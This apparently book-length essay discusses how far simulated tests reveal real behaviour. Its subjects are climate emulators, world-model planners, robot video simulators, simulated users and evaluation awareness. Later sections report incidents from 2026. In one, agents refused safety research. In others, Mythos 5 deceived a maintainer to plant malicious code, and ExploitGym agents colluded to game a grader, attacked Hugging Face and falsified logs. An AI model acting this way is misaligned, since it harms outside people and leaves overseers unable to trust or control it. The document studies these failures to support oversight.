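In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) ran a more demanding test using a climate from the distant past. They trained an ocean emulator on 3,500 months of a pre-industrial CESM2 run, then gave it the winds, surface heating and sunlight from a CESM2 run for 6,000 years ago, when differences in Earth's orbit changed the timing and strength of the seasons. They chose this period because it rearranges familiar conditions without going far beyond them. In any region, at most 0.01% of the ocean temperatures and salinities lay outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7% in a run with rising carbon dioxide.

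The emulator got the pattern of change right. Its changes in the seasonal cycle at the surface of the tropical Pacific had a correlation of 0.84 with CESM2's, compared with 0.90 for an emulator trained on the older climate and tested in the same way. Below the surface the pattern was about as good, but the changes had only 66% of the correct amplitude. The emulator also missed the slow evolution of the deep ocean.

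Part of that success might have come straight from the inputs, since the surface heating already reflects what the ocean below is doing. Subel and Zanna tested this with a network of the same design that received only the surface conditions and had no evolving ocean state. It matched the emulator on the strength of El Niño, so the emulator's good result there is not evidence that it had learned how the ocean works. The emulator's result on seasonal changes below the surface is better evidence of learned dynamics, because its correlation was 0.87, compared with only 0.27 for the surface-only network.

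The pre-industrial emulator became less skilful in the new climate late in its training, and the researchers used an earlier version. A developer who watched only the training error would have kept training. The test's "correct" ocean of 6,000 years ago comes from CESM2, the emulator's parent, so a perfect score would show that the emulator can reproduce CESM2's behaviour in a new climate, but not that either model matches the ocean that existed.

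### Why an agent finds a model's errors

A climate scientist who runs an emulator does not try to make it fail. An agent that plans inside a world model does so without anyone intending it. The planner predicts the cost of many possible plans and keeps the cheapest. If the true cost of a plan is $c$ and the model's error is $e$, the planner compares

$$\hat{c} = c + e$$

and a plan can come out on top because $c$ is low or because $e$ is far below zero. The more plans it tries, the more likely it is to meet a large error in the plan's favour. Suppose that for one plan in 500 the model badly underestimates the cost. A planner that tries 10 plans has a 2% chance of meeting such a plan. A planner that tries 1,000 has an 86% chance, and it will probably choose what it finds. An error that is too rare to matter in ordinary use can then decide the outcome.

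David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem in 2018, in the work that popularized the term "world model". They trained an agent entirely inside a learned model, and the agent learned to exploit the model's errors. They countered this by making the model noisier, as *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) recounts. Later researchers limited rollouts to a few steps, compared the predictions of several models, or made training cautious about actions missing from the data. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys these remedies.

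*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often it still happens. In one task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in a conventional simulator, which stood in for the real world. Success rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling throughout. By the end, the planner had replaced working plans with ones that failed for 52% of the problems it had solved at some point.

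They tried 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so the danger is common but not universal. On a task of swinging up a two-link arm, *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards, probably because its planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

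On the two-room task, the world model's predicted cost separated working plans from failing ones no better than chance, and the best alternative score was only slightly better. Tian and colleagues had more success by checking whether a plan was consistent with its predicted future. They trained a small network to infer the movement between two successive predicted states, and added a penalty to the plan's cost if the plan called for a different movement. With this check, the planner succeeded on 76% of the problems, without any change to the world model.

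They also found that the failing plans had been exploiting errors in the released training data, where some position labels didn't match the images. After the labels were corrected and the model was trained further, the success rate reached 82%. This is as close as a learned model comes to an implementation error, though the error was in the data rather than the code.

### When every sign inside the model looks good

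Training an agent inside a world model gives it even more chances to find the model's errors. Kieto trained an agent to play a game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. The agent practised only in a learned model of the game, in 1,400-step episodes, then played the real game against the opponent supplied with it. In two training runs, the agent repeatedly improved until it won about 30 of 60 real games, then fell to eight or fewer within four to six rounds of further training. The two runs needed nine resets in all. None of the quantities Kieto tracked inside the model, including rewards and deaths, followed these collapses. Their strongest correlation with real wins was 0.37 in absolute value, whereas the number of kills in real games had a correlation of 0.84.

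The agent was learning to stop fighting because the model overestimated the benefit of gathering experience in safety and the training rewards penalised deaths. The model predicted about the right number of fallen towers on the games it had learned from, but 1.79 times too many on the agent's own games. It had passed its checks on a different kind of play from the agent's.

Kieto fixed this by training the model continually on the agent's latest real games, dropping the penalty for deaths, and discouraging the agent from changing too much from the version that had done best in real games. The final agent won 421 of 600 real games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but the supplied opponent also won none from that side when it played itself. The agent's style still reflected the model's weaknesses. The model handled towers well and close combat badly, and the agent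 won by attacking towers, with almost no coordinated fighting.

Robot world models often overestimate how well a robot will perform. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared the success rates of several robot policies (a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) in world models and in a conventional simulator. Two of the world models overestimated success, especially for the weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. Developers often train such models mainly on successful demonstrations, so the models have few failures to learn from. Adding examples of failure can help, but the kind of example may matter. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) compared 140 failures by a robot policy with 140 made by altering a recorded run partway through. The altered runs led to a much larger gap between the model's scores for successes and failures, 0.124 against 0.014. The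 two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures, so how the failures were produced may not fully explain the result.

### Robots in a simulated video

The most encouraging evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), which adapted Veo 2, a video-generation model, to simulate a two-armed robot's surroundings. The model takes the first images from the robot's four cameras and the movements the robot is about to make, and generates what the cameras would show next. The policy controlling the robot responds to those images with new movements, and this loop continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot did its task.

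The team tested eight versions of a policy in the simulator on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and compared the results with those from real robots. The whole project involved more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the policies accurately. Its success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were consistently too low. A developer could use it to pick the better of two policies, but not to tell a customer how often a policy would succeed.

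The team then used an image editor to change the scenes. They laid a coloured cloth behind the objects, added a small or large soft toy, or asked the robot to handle an object that was new to it. They also built the same scenes with real props. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this figure is rough because it rests on so few kinds of change. The simulator was less useful for comparing policies when the object was new, because all of them did badly.

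*PlayWorld* (2026) gives independent support. Its world model learned from a robot's unsupervised play. Across a range of policies, the model's predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.88, based on 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy.

Choromanski and colleagues also looked for dangerous behaviour by using a language model to select scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, so that nobody could tell from the instruction alone whether the robot would act safely. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot moved its gripper to the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team recreated both scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same things.

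The same simulator also produced surprises that were plainly false. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The team reports that contact with small objects is hard to simulate, and that generating consistent video for a minute or more is still an unsolved problem.

### Telling a real surprise from a hallucinated one

The trials with real props settle the matter for the hand and the scissors because they are new measurements of the target. They can rule out behaviour that occurs only in the model, which further study of the video could not do. The team gives examples and not a rate, so we can't tell from them what share of simulated dangers would turn out to be real.

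There was also reason to take these two surprises seriously before the hardware trials, because both were choices the policy made, and the robot's policy is the same program in the simulator and in the world. The video model only had to show a hand next to a block, or scissors on a laptop, and an arm that moved as commanded. By contrast, the object that appeared from nowhere was an event in the simulated world that no action had caused. An investigator can therefore look first at the world model when a surprise depends on objects appearing, vanishing or passing through one another, and at the policy when the scenery is ordinary and only the decision is strange. This distinction is less helpful when the two causes are mixed, for instance when a policy makes a strange decision because the video has shown it a distorted hand.

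How the surprise was found also matters. The team chose its scenes for their hazards and did not search through thousands of actions for the ones that would look worst in the video. In the experiments of Tian and colleagues and of Kieto, an optimiser had exploited the model's errors over many rounds, so an impressive result was more likely to be one of those errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, warning that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but still unsafe for improving them.

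If a developer uses the video simulator and finds that a robot touches people's hands, the finding is worth checking on a real robot. But if the developer then trains the robot in the same simulator until the contact stops, the simulator's earlier agreement with hardware is no longer good evidence. The robot may have learned to avoid hands, or it may have learned movements for which the video model fails to show the contact. The simulated videos would look equally safe in both cases.

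## What does unexpected behaviour in a simulated test show about an AI agent?

In a test of an AI agent, the agent is real and only its surroundings are simulated, whereas a climate run simulates everything. Developers put the program that customers will use, or a close variant of it, in a simulated shop or a small computer network built for the test. The robot policies run on generated video were also real programs in simulated surroundings.

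An agent's next action depends on what it has seen so far, so if a test showed it exactly what it would see in real use, it would behave the same way, apart from the randomness in how language models choose their words. Tests don't match real use exactly, so unexpected behaviour in a test can have several causes. The agent may be inclined to act that way in many settings. The test may contain something that real settings lack, such as a task with no solution. Or the agent may have acted on a belief about its surroundings, for instance that nobody in them was real.

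### Simulated customers are too easy to serve

Testing a customer-service agent requires a customer, and using people is slow and expensive, so developers often use a simulated user. This is a language model with a written brief about who the customer is and what they want. τ-bench, a widely used set of such tests, covers an airline and an online shop. The agent talks to the simulated user, changes records in a database and has to follow company policy. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the right state.

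Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, put people in the customer's place. Their 451 participants worked through 165 tasks with the same agent, and the team compared them with 31 simulated users. For each habit, such as politeness or giving many details at once, the team calculated

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

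where $M$ is how often the simulated users showed the habit and $H$ is how often people did. If people did something in 10% of conversations and simulated users in 30%, the score would be 50.

The team combined these scores with two others into an index from 0 to 100. The two added scores measured whether the agent succeeded as often with simulated users as with people, and whether the two groups rated the conversations similarly. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The best simulated user, the language model DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. It did worst on communication style, scoring 45.1, compared with 87.4 for people.

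The simulated users were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at the start and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people were more likely to object. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. Simulated users also rated the service too kindly. More capable language models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. The human participants were also acting from briefs, so even they may have been more patient than customers with their own money at stake.

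The choice of simulated user can also change an agent's score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent in 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, which typically differed by about 3 points. Sonnet 4.5 may be a better customer, or it may have seen the tasks during training.

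Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had failed all five attempts with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five attempts. Part of this pattern may be luck. An agent that can do a task one time in five will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time, so some of the hardest tasks were probably easier than they looked.

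That kind of luck cannot explain the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Tests with simulated users also predicted the agent's results less accurately for the second group. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have missed these differences.

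A simulated user can also spoil a test without changing the score. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) checked whether seven simulated users kept to their briefs on 375 tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout. Changing the simulated user moved the agent's average score by 15.2 points. In 24.4% of the runs that counted as successes, the simulated user had not kept to its brief.

The simulated users' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. One customer opened with a name and telephone number, although the test was partly about whether the agent would ask for them. This kind of fault lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, but in successful runs the agent got the same score with about one fewer tool call. When a simulated user abandoned its goal, the success rate fell by about 52 points, which a developer would be much more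 likely to notice.

Jain and Sandhu measured how well the simulated user obeyed its brief, not how realistic it was. A user who disobeys the brief can still be realistic, since a real customer might well blurt out a phone number. A language model also wrote and applied most of their criteria. In a separate mechanical check, they found 54 runs in which the simulated user had skipped a required action, including 23 in which it had passed every criterion.

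Checks on simulated users can miss faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users and tested four existing methods of scoring them. Three of the methods caught five or six of the faults, and the fourth, adapted from the comparison with 451 people, caught none. All four missed a simulated user that favoured one agent over its rivals, and some overall scores rose when the simulated user accepted broken work.

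That result weakens the index more than it weakens the comparison behind it. The agent's higher success with simulated customers doesn't depend on the index. The planted faults were also in sessions where people and agents built things such as web apps and games, which are very different from airline bookings. The team's new scoring method caught all ten faults, but the team had also chosen the faults.

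If an agent behaves unexpectedly in a simulated test, the easiest first step is to rerun the test with a different simulated user. Behaviour that appears with only one user probably has something to do with that user. Even if it persists across several, it could still come from a habit they share, such as being too polite to complain.

### Does the agent think it is in a test?

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is in a test, and it can mislead developers in either direction. An agent may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or carelessly because it thinks nothing it does will matter. Suppose that an agent takes its situation for a test in a share $q$ of runs, and that it misbehaves at a rate $m_T$ when it thinks so and $m_R$ when it thinks the situation is real. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is

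$$m = q\,m_T + (1-q)\,m_R$$

The figures in this table are invented. They assume that the agent suspects it is being tested in 90% of test runs and 10% of real tasks.

| Agent | $m_T$ (%) | $m_R$ (%) | Misbehaviour in tests (%) | Misbehaviour at work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves better when it suspects a test | 1 | 10 | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| Behaves worse when it suspects a test | 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 |

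Testing alone would make the first agent look much safer than the second, although the first is more dangerous. To correct for this, a developer needs to know how often the agent suspects a test and how that suspicion affects its behaviour.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, worked on the first of these in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research. They built a simulated version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and made it look as if Anthropic was using it internally. A second language model, the evaluator, played the human user and wrote the results that the agent's tools appeared to return.

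The team measured awareness in two ways. They counted how often a model mentioned, without prompting, that it might be in a test, and they showed a model records of real and simulated work and asked which were tests. Neither measure is enough by itself, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it, or identify tests correctly when asked without having considered the question before.

An AI agent can recognise a simulation from its surroundings or from the task. To separate the two, the team collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code for ordinary work, then ran the same tasks in the simulation, so that only the surroundings differed. The team also compared the ordinary work with its sabotage scenarios, where both the surroundings and the task differed.

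| What the models compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Real work and the same tasks in the simulation | Most did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time |
| Real work and simulated sabotage scenarios | They tended to identify the sabotage scenarios as tests |
| Sabotage scenarios in the new simulation and in the older tool it was built on | Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the older tool more test-like 74% of the time |

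The surroundings were therefore convincing, at least for everyday programming, but the sabotage tasks still aroused suspicion. In the first row, Sonnet 4.5 had done all the real work, while each model judged simulated work of its own, so differences in the models' working styles could have made the comparison easier or harder.

Making the simulated environment more realistic won't stop an agent from suspecting a test if the task itself makes it suspicious. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if the agent would be given the same tasks in real use, because it would presumably be suspicious there too. But many of the dangers they test for arise only in jobs that nobody yet gives to AI models, so there may be no real cases for comparison.

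Without being asked, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus was slightly better than Sonnet at recognising the sabotage tests when asked, so its fewer remarks about testing did not mean it was less able to spot a test.

The evaluator could also rewind a conversation and try again if the agent became suspicious. If the final conversation shows no suspicion, the evaluator may have made the scene convincing, or it may have failed to notice the agent's doubts. The team thought the second effect was small with current models because they make little effort to exploit it.

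The team found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. To find out why, the team changed the scenarios, varying the purpose of the research, the method, whether the work threatened to replace the model, and whether a human user was present. The purpose mattered most. For example, the two models often refused to help make AI models less autonomous.

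The agents also refused some ordinary research, partly because of how the test was set up. The team had told the evaluator to look hard for misbehaviour, and it sometimes turned a harmless request into an objectionable one. In one case, it changed a project to improve a model's mathematics into one to make the model do pupils' homework for them. Such refusals were an artefact of the test, because the evaluator's instructions were partly producing the behaviour they were supposed to reveal. The team wrote further scenarios without that instruction.

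### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, two sets of agents did things in cybersecurity tests that their testers had not expected, and in both cases the targets were real. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes the first case, a test in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated computer network. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. It had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks.

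On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It had invented several people and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and then searched the records for similar behaviour.

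| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The institute found no resulting harm and stressed that the agents had not broken out of anything, since it had given them internet access itself. The nine Mythos 5 runs were also not independent decisions, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them.

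The test setup caused some of the behaviour. In a number of runs, an implementation error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. Some agents with correct instructions also went beyond their scope, so the error was not the whole explanation, but it may have made the behaviour more common. The institute had also never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary.

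In August, the institute said the evidence was mixed on whether Mythos 5 thought its targets were real. Its researchers then rebuilt the situation as a simulation and ran it again with changes. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

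UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its rate of attacks. If the model had attacked because it thought the target was simulated, this should have made attacks rarer. The result suggests that the model's claim that the target was simulated was more an excuse for the attacks than their cause.

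The replays leave some room for doubt. A model that has already concluded it is in a simulation may treat "this person is real" as part of the simulation. Its answer to a direct question may also differ from whatever guided it during the task. The targets in the replays really were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even when its reasons were bad. In the original test, the same kind of reasoning had led it to the wrong conclusion about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues judged the reasons rather than the conclusion, which is sensible because an agent at work will have only its reasons to rely on.

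Anthropic examined the original records separately. Its report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), also counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but their outputs more often stated that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the decrease.

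The replays cannot settle that disagreement if $m_R$ and $q$ changed together from one model to the next. A lower rate of attacks could result from a lower $m_R$, which is what matters outside tests, or only from a higher $q$. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to compare models in situations that make them equally suspicious.

An agent can also be wrong about its surroundings because it was misinformed. Anthropic has described four other incidents in tests built by one of its partners. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Claude reasonably believed that its targets were simulated, and the main fault lay with the people who had described the surroundings to it. These four cases therefore can't be used in the same way to judge what Claude would do to targets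 it had reason to think were real.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The second incident was much larger. In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program using one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

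Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. Most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose usual filters OpenAI had turned off for the test.

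The trouble began because some tasks were unintentionally impossible. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, and it is often hard to tell in advance which ones. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed signs of other agents at work. The first message on what became their main message board was a request for help from an agent that had concluded, after seven hours, that its task had no solution.

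Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the proof for any task without doing it. They didn't just hand it in, because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained the proof. Over the next few days, hundreds of them worked together on ways to deceive this grader. They attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding out how the grader worked.

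OpenAI was not using such a grader, and the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had. They correctly believed they were in a test but misunderstood how it worked, and that mistake led them to attack a real company.

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
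|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. They had about 1,300 records, many millions of words long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to favour the agents it was reading about. Some agents had also found ways to falsify records of their own actions. At least 7% of the records contained falsified entries, though all those the investigators found were small experiments.

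The evidence is clearer that the agents knew they were doing something their operators did not want. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and others described the attack as out of scope. The investigators found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. A few agents held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

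Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% took part. But most of the agents OpenAI had launched never found the board, and those that did had usually gone looking for a way to cheat. The 90% figure therefore describes what agents did once they were among such agents, and is little guide to how often an agent would end up there.

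The presence of other agents may have influenced how each one behaved. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents took assignments from one another, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn something. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned during training to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain part of this.

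To measure the group's effect, someone would have to give the same model the same impossible task with and without the message board. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the incident. Their account of the agents' motives therefore rests on what the agents wrote, which is weaker evidence than such an experiment would provide. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 often gave a reason for its attacks that did not seem to be their cause.

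### Are the tests too contrived to matter?

Developers can reasonably object that tests like these create the misbehaviour they find. The testers set impossible tasks, removed the usual filters, left out obvious rules and let the agents run for days. The agents may also have guessed that they were in an exercise. On this view, the July incidents are artefacts of the test setup, like the pattern that disappears when a modeller changes the shape of the grid cells.

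The objection is partly right. Broken tasks contributed to both incidents, and AISI says its design choices for the test made the behaviour possible to some degree. Neither incident happened under the conditions an ordinary customer gets. When AISI published its report, it had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, and it said it could not tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

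We can't estimate that likelihood from the number of runs either. The nine runs out of 43 come from one difficult challenge, with agents that could help one another. The five other models took no unsanctioned actions, but this is no better evidence about ordinary use. When something fails to happen in $n$ independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about $3/n$. Even if we pool the five models' 44 runs as though they came from a single model, that limit is about 7%. An action that an agent takes once in 10,000 tasks would almost certainly not appear in 44 runs, but it would occur about 100 times in a million tasks.

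The objection is weaker as an explanation of what the agents did. The task in the test was impossible, but people outside tests also ask for things that can't be done, and they describe problems wrongly. An agent that responds by deceiving a stranger has a fault, which a broken test can reveal as well as a sound one. Besides, some of the Mythos 5 agents had instructions that would have let them solve the task properly.

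The agents' targets were also real. In July, a maintainer received the malicious code and a company had to shut the agents out. These events cannot be model-only behaviour, although the conditions that led to them may be rare. By contrast, if an agent deletes simulated records in a test, we still don't know whether it would delete real ones.

The records suggest that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not think it was all a game, since they often distinguished between the program they were allowed to attack and the company they were not. There is more evidence that Mythos 5 thought so, because it often said that its targets were simulated. But it said so for bad reasons, and telling it that the target was real made no difference to how often it attacked.

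Even if an agent sincerely believed it was in a simulation, its behaviour would not be much less worrying. An agent that decides on weak evidence that the people it deals with are simulated could decide the same about real people in actual use, on equally weak evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies and recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even when the agent says it is in a simulation.

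## What should overseers do while a surprise is unexplained?

Explaining a surprise can take years. CESM2's took four, and the argument over the Berkeley water program lasted seven. An overseer whose AI agent behaves strangely in a test has to decide much sooner whether to carry on as planned, restrict what the agent may do, or stop using it until somebody finds the cause.

### When to hold back

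One way to decide is to compare the expected loss from carrying on with the cost of waiting. Let $p$ be the chance that the behaviour is real, so that the agent would do the same in actual use. Let $L$ be the loss if it is real and the overseer ignores it, and $C$ the cost of holding the agent back. The overseer should hold back when

$$p \times L > C$$

Suppose that $p$ is 0.05, $L$ is 1,000 and $C$ is 20. The expected loss from carrying on is 50, which is more than $C$, so the overseer should hold. If the team then replays the test several times and the behaviour does not return, $p$ might drop to 0.01. The expected loss would then be 10, which is less than $C$, so the overseer should proceed. The break-even value of $p$ is $C/L$, or 0.02.

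Restricting the agent can be better than either. Suppose requiring a person to approve every deletion would prevent 90% of the loss and cost 6.

| Choice | Expected cost if $p$ = 0.05 | Expected cost if $p$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 50 | 10 |
| Restrict | 5 + 6 = 11 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Stop | 20 | 20 |

With these invented numbers, stopping is best only if $p$ is above 14%, and carrying on is best only if $p$ is below about 0.7%. Between those values, a middle course is best. The IPCC took a similar course when it gave the hot climate models less weight without discarding them.

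A serious weakness of the rule is that people usually disagree about $p$. By the odds calculation used earlier for a surprising climate result, clean replays can lower $p$ from 5% to 1% only if they are about five times as likely when the behaviour isn't real as when it is. An agent that recognises the replays as tests may behave well in them whether or not the behaviour is real. Clean replays would then be equally likely in both cases, and $p$ should stay at 5%. Two overseers can therefore watch the same replays, apply the rule correctly and make opposite decisions.

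$L$ can be even harder to agree on. A company can put a price on deleted records, but there is no agreed figure for the harm of losing control of a powerful AI system. If $L$ is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even point falls from 2% to 0.002%. Someone who started at 5% would then need evidence that lowered the odds by a factor of about 2,600 before proceeding, which a few replays can't provide. If overseers set $L$ high enough, they will hold back every system that has ever behaved unexpectedly.

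It also matters who does the calculation, because a company bears most of $C$ itself but only part of $L$. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, notes that outside scientists would suffer as much as anyone from a catastrophic loss of control, but would gain far less than AI companies' employees from moving fast. Cotra gives this as a reason to expect that outsiders would trade speed for safety differently.

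### Keeping the evidence

Testers can make $p$ easier to estimate by writing down what they expect before they run a test. Whether a fault counts as an implementation error or an artefact depends on what the developer believed, and people remember their beliefs differently once they have seen the result. If UK AISI had written down its assumption that agents would leave outsiders alone without being told to, a colleague might have questioned it. The evidence for this practice is mostly indirect, like this example, and a list of expectations won't include possibilities nobody has thought of.

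The evidence is stronger for saving everything needed to rerun a test. Kleppin and colleagues could check for a one-off numerical fault because they could restart their climate model from earlier points, whereas Edmonds and Hales had to guess how the original tag model handled ties.

To rerun an AI agent's surprising behavior, testers need the program and its random seed, along with the exact version of the language model, its instructions, its tools, the simulated user and the state of the simulated computer. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could not rerun anything with the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it. A company can take a dangerous model out of use and still keep a secure copy for reruns.

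Overseers need to protect logs from the agents they describe, which climate scientists don't have to do with a model's output files. Some of the agents involved in that attack had found ways to falsify their own records. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical. One of its employees had already spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and a later team had spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

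### Who gets to investigate?

The water dispute is a good argument for sharing code. The Princeton group spent more than two years asking for a program, then found the flaw within months of getting it. Cotra makes a similar case for AI companies. She thinks it is too early to have outsiders verify the companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants investigators to supply the missing evidence by publishing as much of it as they can.

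She expects other companies to learn from the details and try to reproduce them, and scientists outside the industry to form their own opinions. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing friendly ones. Her own team's report on Hugging Face did not fully meet this standard, because it described the team's methods but left out the prompts and code they had used to analyse the records. She accepts that trade secrets will always require some omissions.

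On 28 July, a few weeks after that attack, METR set out what a thorough investigation of such an incident would involve. According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, it wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. An investigation would begin with what happened:

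- which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards switched on;
- how each agent's reasoning changed during the incident;
- whether the agents deceived people or colluded with one another;
- whether they would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances.

It would then look for the cause in the model's training. Researchers would ask whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for doing well at tasks, had encouraged the behaviour. They would also ask whether the behaviour had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned remedy would deal with the cause.

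METR says that to answer these questions, outsiders would have to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they would also do ablations, retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This is closest to what NCAR's team did when it removed the limit on ice crystals, but retraining a large model costs far more than deleting a line of code. METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the results of a narrower one first.

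The August investigation at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. It dealt mostly with the week from 7 to 13 July and did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI conducted its own inquiry (opening reprinted by beSpacific, 2026). OpenAI could redact the text, but Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it.

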